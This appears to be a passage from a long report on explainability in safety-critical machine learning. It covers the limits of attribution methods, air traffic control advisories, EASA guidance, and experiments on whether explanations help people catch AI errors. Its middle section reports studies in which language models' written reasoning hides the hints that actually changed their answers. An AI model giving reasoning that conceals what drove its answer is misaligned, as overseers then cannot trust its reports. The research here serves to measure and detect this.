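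Suppose a detector's confidence depends only on brightness. It is 0.7 for the current image and 0.5 on average, so a complete method must give brightness a score of +0.2. An engineer can't tell from this score whether confidence would rise, fall or stay the same if the image got slightly brighter.

The theorem generalises this. An engineer has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as "confidence rises" and "confidence falls", using only the scores. It holds under two conditions:

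- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference data include values further away.
- The model is flexible enough to behave very differently further away, for instance by following a line with several bends. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but linear models aren't.

Under these conditions, every decision rule satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the other behaviour is present. Both are worst cases over all allowed models. A rule with 90% sensitivity has at most 10% specificity, which an engineer could match by ignoring the scores and guessing.

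This is a worst case, so SHAP may not mislead people about every network, but they need some further reason to trust it about theirs. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients and LIME, did much better on some tabular datasets. No method did well on images, but each feature was a single pixel, and a safety engineer rarely needs to know the effect of one pixel. Scoring groups of features may be more promising. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for separate features can fail even for very simple functions, but scores for groups can succeed.

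Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a method that does work, which is to vary the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate L. An engineer tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ of its current value and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen threshold. This never raises a false alarm for a feature that has no effect. If the feature can change the output by at least ε within that distance, the chance of detecting it is:

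1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the term in brackets is 0.6, and five trials give a detection rate of about 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features. To test ten pixels of a watermark together, an engineer needs roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%. The result applies to one image at a time, and a useful value of L is hard to find for a large network, but the engineer knows how often the test would miss a real dependence.

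### Does written reasoning match what drove the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is a faithful explanation only if the answer depends on it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four earlier tests of this dependence. Researchers ask for the answer without the reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite mistakes or filler, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies the same idea to individual reasoning steps in 16 leading models, measuring whether each step is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

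Other researchers plant a cue, much as they do with images. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this to 12 open-weight models. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and another was that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Across 498 questions, the hints led models to switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with the number of parameters.

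The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those about an earlier conversation. The second figure may be too low, because that hint changed only about 11% of answers and some of those might have changed without it.

Mentions of the hint were much rarer in the final answers than in the reasoning. A rough keyword count found them in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Someone who read only the answer could not have told what had influenced it.

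These percentages also depend on who is grading. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic graders to the same 10,276 cases:

| Grader | Cases counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then three language models for the unclear cases | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the answer depended on the hint | 69.7% |

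Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the combined grader and seventh with Claude. The two graders differed most on the professor's opinion, with figures of 97.3% and 53.9%. Models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own conclusion. For a safety case, the stricter standard is better, because an assessor can't tell from a passing mention what determined the answer.

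Both of Young's studies grade only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so they estimate how often reasoning omits a real influence, but not how often it reports one that had no effect. Tests with hints also miss some kinds of unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, including models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. *Position* (2026) describes a test that needs no planted hint. Researchers change the factors in the question that the reasoning presents as decisive, then check whether the new answer follows the stated rule.

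### Defeating a claim and supporting it

It seems natural to treat explanations as stronger evidence against a model than for it. If a map shows that a detector relies on the zebra crossing, it can defeat the claim that the detector will work on other roads. If the map highlights the pedestrian, it supports that claim only weakly, because the detector may have some other fault. With the pneumonia model, for example, one bad rule about asthma was enough to stop its use, and no number of sensible rules would have made up for it.

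The argument is sound for the pneumonia model because the rule was the model. A heat map is only an indication, so its value depends on how often it flags a real fault and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that their detector relies on the crossing. Bayes' theorem gives the chance after they see the map:

| Flags detectors that rely on the crossing | Flags detectors that don't | Chance of reliance after a flag | Chance of reliance after no flag |
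|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| 90% | 85% | 21% | 14% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |

These rates are illustrative. With the method in the top row, a flag triples the engineers' suspicion, while a clean map barely reduces it, as expected when both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are low. The middle row resembles the watermark experiment, in which maps highlighted the mark whether or not the network used it, so even a flag provides almost no evidence. With the method in the bottom row, a clean map is strong evidence.

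Engineers should therefore follow up even a good flag with an intervention before rejecting the detector. If the detector misses many more pedestrians when the crossing is removed from the images, the claim about other roads fails. The measured failure rate still holds for an operating domain that contains only people on crossings, but the engineers have lost a reason to extend it beyond that domain.

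### When does a clean explanation count?

For a clean map to be stronger evidence, engineers need to get closer to the bottom row of the table and be able to prove it. This requires a method that has passed the randomisation checks on their own type of network, a named fault that the method would have revealed, and a measured detection rate for that fault. They need to name the fault because "nothing looks wrong" doesn't rule out any particular fault.

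Developers could estimate how often an explanation method misses a fault, and how often it raises a false alarm, by planting the fault themselves. For example, they could train 30 copies of a pedestrian detector on images in which nearly every pedestrian is on a crossing, and another 30 on images in which pedestrians and crossings are unrelated. After confirming by intervention which copies rely on crossings, they would give the explanation maps to an analyst who doesn't know which copies are which. If the analyst flagged all 30 faulty copies and none of the others, the method would miss at most about 10% of such faults and raise false alarms at most about 10% of the time, each with 95% confidence. If the real detector's map then showed no sign of the fault, that would be reasonably good evidence that the detector doesn't rely on crossings.

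Evidence that a method detects one planted cue wouldn't show that it detects other faults. A method that finds a hospital tag may miss a blurred background, and planted cues are usually stronger than those a network picks up by accident. Tests of written reasoning have the same limit, since models mention some kinds of hint far more often than others.

Once engineers can name the fault, they can often test for it directly by removing the crossing from the images, which takes fewer resources than training 60 detectors and doesn't depend on a map. Explanations are most needed for faults that nobody has thought of, but nobody can measure a detection rate for those faults. A clean explanation is worth including as separate evidence in a safety case mainly when engineers can't remove the suspected cue without spoiling the image, as with the general blur of a background or the style of a particular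 camera.

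## How is a technical justification turned into an explanation for an operator?

Faithfulness tests help an assessor decide whether to believe a claim about a component. An air traffic controller who has to act on the component's advice needs a much shorter explanation, often with different content.

### One case and a few seconds

Operators decide about one output at a time, rather than about thousands of future outputs at once as assessors do. Suppose tests show that at most one in 10,000 of a tool's recommendations would bring two aircraft too close together. That may be a good reason to install the tool, but it doesn't help an air traffic controller recognise a bad recommendation when it appears.

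Assessors also have more time, and they may reject a safety case that has a gap, so the people writing it try to include everything. A controller may have only ten seconds, while also talking to a pilot. An explanation for the controller therefore has to leave out almost everything, and the hard part is choosing what to keep.

In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on everyday explanation and found that people's questions are usually contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened generally wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. People also rarely want every cause, and look instead for one or two, often the ones that made the difference.

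A controller who asks "Why turn this aircraft right?" might mean "Why not left?", "Why not the other aircraft?" or "Why now?", and each question has a different answer. A SHAP score doesn't help answer any of them, because it compares the output with an average over other cases. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) recommends giving such users contrastive information in several levels of detail, at quiet times when there is no conflict to solve. Quiet times are good for learning how a tool works, but a controller can't wait for one while resolving a conflict.

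An explanation also has to fit with the rest of the controller's work. Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is happening around them situation awareness. In Mica Endsley's widely used account, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant objects, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what they will do next. A controller, for example, has to notice two aircraft at the same height, realise that their paths cross, and foresee how close they will come. Someone who reads an instruction without looking at the traffic may lose all three. Predicted paths drawn on the radar display keep the controller's attention on the aircraft, whereas a separate chart of feature scores draws it away.

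Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque use a chart of this kind in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2025). They trained a small neural network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone, and drew a bar for each input to show how sensitive the network's estimate of future reward was to it. Near the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were the tallest, which they interpret as a focus on safety. But the zone never moved during training, so the network couldn't learn the effect of moving it. Even if the bars were faithful, they wouldn't show a controller whether the aircraft could safely have passed on the other side. The researchers call the chart a preliminary approach and report no trial with controllers.

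### Who asks, and for what purpose?

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, list eight groups of people who may need an explanation. Three of them use the system or receive its results:

- people affected by an output that someone else handles, such as hospital patients
- end users, such as car drivers, who both use the system and bear the consequences
- expert users, such as clinicians and remote pilots, who may be accountable for acting on an output but are not directly affected by it.

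The other five are regulators, the companies that put the system into service, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. McDermid and colleagues then describe six purposes, which call for different kinds of explanation:

| Purpose | What the explanation should cover | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity about the model or its outputs | The whole model or one output | Before, during or after use |
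| Compliance with law, regulation or good practice | The whole model or one output | Before, during or after use |
| Confidence in an output before acting on it | Mainly that output | At the time |
| Consent and control, such as taking over from an automated car | One output | At the time |
| Challenging an output | That output | Afterwards |
| Continual improvement | The whole model and single outputs | Not specified |

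Operators at work mostly need explanations for two purposes, confidence and control. These purposes require the explanation to arrive with the output, so they leave the least time to check whether it is faithful. But the same operator may want to challenge the tool's advice at a debriefing an hour later, and could then read a much longer explanation. Designers should therefore plan explanations around purposes as well as job titles. The researchers drew the six purposes from their own experience with developers, companies and regulators, and they call for studies to confirm them.

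They add that the answers to some questions depend partly on the developers' decisions. If a controller asks why a tool gives so much weight to an aircraft's speed, a full answer has to include what the developers decided when they trained the tool. That answer takes longer than ten seconds to give, so it belongs in the controller's own training.

### Five attributes of an explanation in service

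The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar division in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance ahead of formal rules. Development and post-operations explainability is for the people who build, approve and investigate systems. Operational explainability is for end users, including pilots, controllers and their supervisors, and maintenance engineers. These users need understandable information about how the system reached its result.

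Developers start by working out, for each relevant output, how much explanation the user needs (Objective EXP-10). EASA then gives five attributes that make an explanation possible to assess:

- **Understandability (EXP-11):** The explanation is clear and unambiguous, and the user can take it in while doing the task.
- **Relevance (EXP-12):** The user can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed or the source of its data. Two pilots who rely on different weather sources, for example, may need to know which one the system used.
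- **Level of abstraction (EXP-13 and EXP-14):** The amount of detail suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system. Where the system allows customisation, users can adjust the detail themselves.
- **Timeliness (EXP-15 and EXP-16):** The explanation comes when the user needs it, and more detail is available on request. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because this changes how the aircraft flies.
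- **Validity (EXP-17):** The explanation is valid for each output it accompanies.

These attributes can conflict, since more detail may make an explanation more relevant but too slow to read. EASA accepts that a real-time explanation may bring no benefit in a time-critical situation, and that the system can explain itself afterwards. Until then, users have to rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls latent explainability.

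EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail. Even if they do, designing explanations with less detail for them is risky, because a controller who trusts a poor tool has the greatest need for information that could expose its errors.

Validity is the attribute closest to faithfulness, and the least developed. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives for the other four attributes but none for EXP-17, the validity objective. An explanation could therefore be clear, relevant, brief and timely but still false, and the developer would have to look outside EASA's guidance for a test that would detect this.

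The amount of explanation depends on how much authority the system has:

| Level | Example | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augments perception | A display that detects traffic better | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
| 1B: assists decisions | A tool that suggests the best airport for a diversion | Enough to judge and use the suggestion |
| 2A: cooperates | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to work with it, including feedback on its actions |
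| 2B: collaborates | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a shared plan |
| 3A: acts alone, but a person can override it | Drones, several of which one person manages | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B: fully autonomous | A flight with no human operator | Nothing, because there is no operator |

For Level 2B, EASA adds objectives on situation awareness. The system should reinforce the user's awareness with information that suits the phase of operation and the user's tasks, and leave out what they don't need (HF-02). It should also support a shared understanding of the situation with the user (HF-03).

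Level 3A is probably the hardest case because the operator doesn't watch the system continuously. An alert may reach someone who doesn't know the situation and has only seconds to understand it. Explaining the system's last action is of little use until the operator knows where the aircraft is and what is near it.

EASA (2026) announced in June that its proposed third issue covers Level 3 in more depth and adds other techniques, including reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the opening chapters, reports that the division between operational and development explainability remains. It also describes two arrangements for supervising Level 3 systems, one in which a person steps in only when alerted and one in which an independent system takes over the monitoring. In a September paper, EASA (2026) advised aviation authorities to ask whether the human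 role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. The five attributes and the objective numbers above come from the 2024 issue, so developers should check them against the new text before designing to them.

### One advisory for three readers

In a hypothetical example, aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, both at flight level 350 (about 35,000 feet) and 480 knots. A is 48 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 45.2 nautical miles away. If neither turns, they will pass 2 nautical miles apart in just under six minutes. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

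A neural network trained on controllers' past solutions recommends that aircraft A turn 10 degrees right. An ordinary program calculates that the aircraft will then pass 7.7 miles apart. This and the other distances in the example ignore wind and the time an aircraft takes to turn.

The certifier is deciding whether controllers may use the tool at all, and might read this:

> If aircraft turn within two minutes of an advisory, at most one conflict in 10,000 will end with less than the required separation (95% confidence). The claim covers conflicts between two aircraft in level flight in this sector. The aircraft kept the required separation in all 30,000 independent simulated conflicts, which were representative of the sector's traffic.

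This version leaves out aircraft A and B and adds the operating domain and a condition about how fast people respond. Without that condition, the certifier might assume that the result also covers slow responses. This version gives only an average, which could hide frequent failures when aircraft meet at a narrow angle, so the full safety case should include results for each type of conflict.

Now suppose that A turns three minutes after the advisory appeared, and the aircraft pass 4.8 miles apart. An investigator needs an account of this event:

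At 10:00:00, the tool recommends that aircraft A turn 10 degrees right. The screen shows a predicted distance of 7.7 miles and no deadline. The controller accepts the advisory at 10:02:40, and A turns at 10:03:00, when the predicted distance has fallen to 4.8 miles. If A had turned at 10:02:00, the aircraft would have passed 5.8 miles apart.

The investigator's version leaves out the failure rate, which can't explain why separation was lost on this occasion, and adds times, the contents of the screen and a counterfactual. Without the contents of the screen, the investigator might blame the controller for being slow and miss that the screen showed no deadline. Someone still has to ask the controller why they waited, because the record doesn't show it.

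EASA's guidance on recorded data is also meant to let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find where communication between the person and the system broke down. This may require recording voices or actions at the workstation.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that could help with such a review. It links each conflict to its type, the strategy that an agent called Mallard chose, and the resulting change of plan. Users can replay the process step by step. A neural network has no list of strategies to replay, so investigators would need the exact inputs and the version of the network to run it again and intervene.

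The controller, who has to decide before any of this happens, might see:

> Turn A right 10° by 10:02 to pass 7.7 miles behind B. A 10° left turn would leave only 3.7 miles between them. This assumes B keeps its heading and level. Alternatively, descend A to flight level 330.

The first line is the instruction and its expected result. The second answers "Why not left?". The last two give a limit and another way out, which the controller can use if, for example, a storm lies to A's right. Most of the certifier's version has gone, and every omission or possible omission carries a risk:

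| Information | Possible error if the controller lacks it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline | A turns too late | On the screen |
| The assumption about B | The controller turns B as well, and the predicted distance no longer holds | On the screen |
| An alternative | The controller accepts poor advice because nothing else is ready | On the screen |
| The tool's failure rate and operating domain | The controller assumes that the tool is always right, or uses it for climbing aircraft | In training, with a warning on the screen outside the domain |
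| How the network learned | The controller assumes that it compares every option | In training |

The designers could also display a confidence level for each advisory. Before they do, they should check that advisories marked 90% are sound about nine times in ten. Otherwise, displaying the number could make controllers more likely to accept bad advice.

### Simple or faithful?

The comparison with a left turn is correct, but it may be unrelated to why the network recommended a right turn. The network learned to imitate controllers and may have chosen right because they usually chose right in similar traffic. The ordinary program calculated the 3.7 miles separately.

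The comparison therefore justifies the advice without describing how the network computed it. This may help a controller who needs to know whether a right turn is safe, because they can check the distances against the radar. If the line began "Right because", it would be a claim about the network, and it might be false. Controllers might conclude that the tool always compares both directions and stop comparing them themselves. The designers can avoid this by presenting the distances as facts about the traffic and explaining in training where they come from.

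Giving operators a full account of the network would not solve the problem. CORDIS quotes José Manuel Cordero, coordinator of TAPAS, a European project on explainable air traffic tools, who compares the problem to explaining chess moves. He says some moves need no explanation and others need a lot, but beyond a certain point more detail adds nothing and users "simply have to trust the underlying logic". That trust is reasonable only if somebody else has tested the logic, so the safety case has to establish more when the operator's explanation is shorter.

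According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, air traffic controllers who tried a learned tool in the MAHALO project were open to using it but reluctant to base decisions on its outputs without inspecting them.

Another option is to give operators limits and warnings instead of reasons. Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos surveyed 34 experts, including controllers, airport specialists and software developers, for *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust in Automated ATM*. The experts wanted explanations based on the main factors, with examples and visuals, and also wanted to know when a tool was likely to perform badly. Under EASA's objectives, users should have procedures for responding when the system leaves its operating domain or its confidence drops (EXP-18), and should learn of unsafe conditions in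 time to act (EXP-19).

Engineers can evaluate a warning more easily than a reason, because they can count how many errors it precedes and how often it is a false alarm. Suppose a tool gives bad advice once in 1,000 times, and a warning accompanies 90% of the bad advice and 2% of the good advice. Out of 100,000 advisories, 90 bad ones and 1,998 good ones will carry the warning, so only about one warning in 23 is justified. Controllers may soon learn to ignore it. A warning also covers only weaknesses that developers know about or can detect, and it doesn't help the controller decide what to do instead.

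A good warning should sometimes reduce the user's trust in the system. EASA notes that an explanation that reports a malfunction won't improve that trust, so designers shouldn't judge explanations by how much trust they create.

### What happened when controllers tried the designs

At Alicante airport in Spain, controllers helped to shape an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, started with a scheme from military command systems. It has six levels of detail, which take from ten seconds to more than an hour to absorb. They shortened the reading times and removed levels that controllers found unnecessary, which left four:

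1. an overview of expected traffic, readable in under five seconds
2. the new sequence and the main reason for a change, in under ten seconds
3. the data behind the change, in under a minute
4. a log of all changes, for a debriefing of one to five minutes.

Controllers told the designers that at busy times they may need only the recommendation and a brief explanation. The designers tried several ways to explain each aircraft's place in the sequence and settled on the simplest, "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. If two aircraft swap places, the text also shows which one is now first. Controllers can click for more detail.

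This is quick to read, but it mostly shows controllers what changed, not why. If an aircraft slowed down unexpectedly, for instance, the controller might have to open the third level to find out. The expected time depends partly on a learned model that predicts when each arriving aircraft will land. If the prediction is wrong, the sequence and its explanation will be wrong in the same way, so the explanation won't reveal the error. A range of times would at least show controllers that the order might change again.

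In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe three versions of an advisory that MAHALO's designers built for resolving a conflict between two aircraft. The simplest showed only a line for the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The third also included a short text giving the intended distance between the aircraft.

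The designers expected explanations to help most when the advice differed from what the controller would have done. To vary how closely the advice matched each controller's own solutions, they recorded how 34 controllers each solved 36 conflicts and tried to train a personal model for each controller. There was too little data for these models to work well, so Westin and colleagues based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's solutions. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* notes that, from the controller's point of view, a tool can do "a strange thing" for reasons the controller understands, or the right thing for no apparent reason. The second case can also be dangerous, because a controller who doesn't know why good advice was good can't tell when similar advice will be bad.

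More explanation did not always make a solution easier to understand. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays with 21 experienced controllers and students. Conflicts between aircraft were solved by a genetic algorithm, which searches for solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. The plain display showed only the algorithm's solution, while a heat map added the safe and dangerous areas it had found. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with alternatives and the latest point at which the solution would still work.

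| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool generated it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool generated it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

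People found the solution harder to understand with the extra displays, which also did not improve their sense of why the algorithm had chosen it. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary and may be useful for training. But the ratings measure only how well people felt they understood. The storyboard's alternatives and time limit resemble the last two lines of the illustrative advisory, so such additions may not help, even if they seem sensible.

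Project Bluebird, a British collaboration that includes the air traffic service NATS, based its display on a concept that controllers already use, "relevant aircraft", which are those that limit what a controller can safely do with a particular flight. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents, neither of which used machine learning. Hawk follows rules, and its display highlighted the relevant aircraft. Falcon optimises the paths of many aircraft together, and its display also showed their planned routes.

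The highlighting let controllers see that Hawk was too cautious, without their having to learn anything about its code. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". The controllers found Falcon harder to follow because its plans for all the other flights were "a lot to interpret".

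Procter and colleagues found that controllers did not necessarily trust an agent they could follow. They also judged whether it worked to their professional standards, which a safe agent could still fail to meet. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. If the agent's planning was poor, the display was useful because it let the controller see this. However, the sessions were an early evaluation of the displays and did not measure how often the controllers' criticisms were correct.

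## Do explanations help operators catch the component's mistakes?

Researchers test whether explanations help people catch mistakes by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and recording their decisions. This is a fairer test of whether a display protects anyone than asking controllers if it is clear. In most of the experiments that directly tested the effect of explanations, they did little to help people reject bad advice, and in some they made people more likely to accept it.

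### Count right and wrong advice separately

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes effective collaboration with AI as accepting its output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. People can fail at this by over-relying on the AI or by rejecting good advice.

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. In this invented example, clinicians use the tool first without explanations and then with them:

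| Clinicians' decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a right answer | 72 | 86 |
| Reject a right answer | 18 | 4 |
| Accept a wrong answer | 4 | 8 |
| Reject a wrong answer | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 88 |

Accuracy rises by ten percentage points, and the clinicians would probably say they trust the tool more, but they now catch only two of its ten errors instead of six. The tool is right nine times out of ten, so almost anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise average accuracy. Whether patients are better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Either way, a safety argument that relies on clinicians to catch the tool's errors is now much weaker.

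Some studies can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, though the researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

A good experiment also needs a group that works without advice, because someone who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. The tool did harm only if they would have been right without it.

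### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on.

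Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

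The researchers had tried to make the bias obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Passing the faithfulness tests would not have been enough to make these explanations useful, because a clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone still has to work out that the model is responding to age and that age is a poor reason for this diagnosis.

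Average accuracy can also hide the harm done by biased predictions. Suppose a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for 90% of patients and like the biased one for the other 10%. On these figures, clinicians shown heat maps would be about three points more accurate on average than with no model, but nine points less accurate for the 10% of patients with biased predictions. A trial that reported only the average would make the model look like a success.

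### Seeing the formula, missing the error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an interpretable model, which people can read for themselves, avoids this problem. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone got the same estimates from a simple formula, but only some people could see the formula and its weights.

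The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, which led it to overvalue an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula, including the bathroom weight that caused the error, corrected its estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels had the same result.

Seeing the formula did help people predict its estimates when it used only two features. Engineers sometimes treat this ability as proof that a person understands a model, but a person can predict a model's output without noticing that it is wrong.

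Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that participants would not do well by always agreeing with the AI or by ignoring it.

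On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words, were right 88% of the time. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pattern was similar on the logic questions.

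Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explanations of its answer improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise, so participants soon learned to be careful. One participant described ignoring the AI after following it to two wrong answers.

### Why the averages can look good

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, seem to conflict on whether explanations help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to performance. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), by the same researchers, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation.

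The newer result is a reason for caution about claiming that explanations never help. But it comes from comparing different experiments, so something else about the studies with explanations could account for the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. It also measures improvement over people working alone, without separating cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. If the AI is usually right, accepting its advice more often could produce the same result.

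Both analyses found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations in the 2024 analysis and 0.35 in the 2026 analysis. The 2026 figure comes from a small part of the data, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI alone.

Much depends on who is better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

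| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when to overrule the AI, but people who could barely detect a fake review couldn't, and they would have done better by always accepting its answer. This is awkward for safety engineers, who often add a learned component because it is better than people at a task and then rely on those people to catch its errors.

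### Air traffic controllers and surgeons

Members of the public guessing apartment prices may not represent professionals well. The MAHALO project tested working air traffic controllers on a radar simulator. Westin and colleagues analysed results from 32 of them. Each controller handled 18 short runs and saw advice in all three of the project's displays, which ranged from a plain heading line to a diagram with text.

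Extra information had no significant overall effect on how the controllers responded. If anything, it made them less positive about the advice. Westin and colleagues think this is because the fuller displays showed the planned distance between the aircraft more clearly, so controllers could more easily compare it with the distance they preferred. In one scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the tool's typically left its planned distance unchanged, while those who usually kept a different distance changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

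That is a small but encouraging sign, because the controllers used the display to decide whether the advice met their own standard. But it comes from groups of only nine and is one of many comparisons. The trial also didn't test whether controllers catch dangerous errors, because the researchers' optimised advice aimed for between 6.6 and 10.7 miles, more than the required five.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, concluded from the same project that controllers don't need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. That may be true for controllers' comfort and workload, but they can't know in advance which advice is right. The same guidelines recommend more transparency when a controller and a tool disagree. This is more useful for safety, but it doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

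*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which explanations gave surgeons little benefit. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with saliency maps too. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with the maps added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Practice could account for some of the improvement, since the conditions always came in that order. The averages also combine scans the AI got right with scans it got wrong, so they don't show whether the maps helped surgeons catch its mistakes.

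*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, found that the work is safe even though controllers can't depend on their tools in every situation. Through experience and conversations with colleagues, controllers learn where each tool is unreliable and how to work around it. An explanation of a single output wouldn't teach them a tool's general weaknesses. Learning these also takes time, so controllers will lack this protection at first when a component is new or has just been retrained.

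### Why do people miss the errors?

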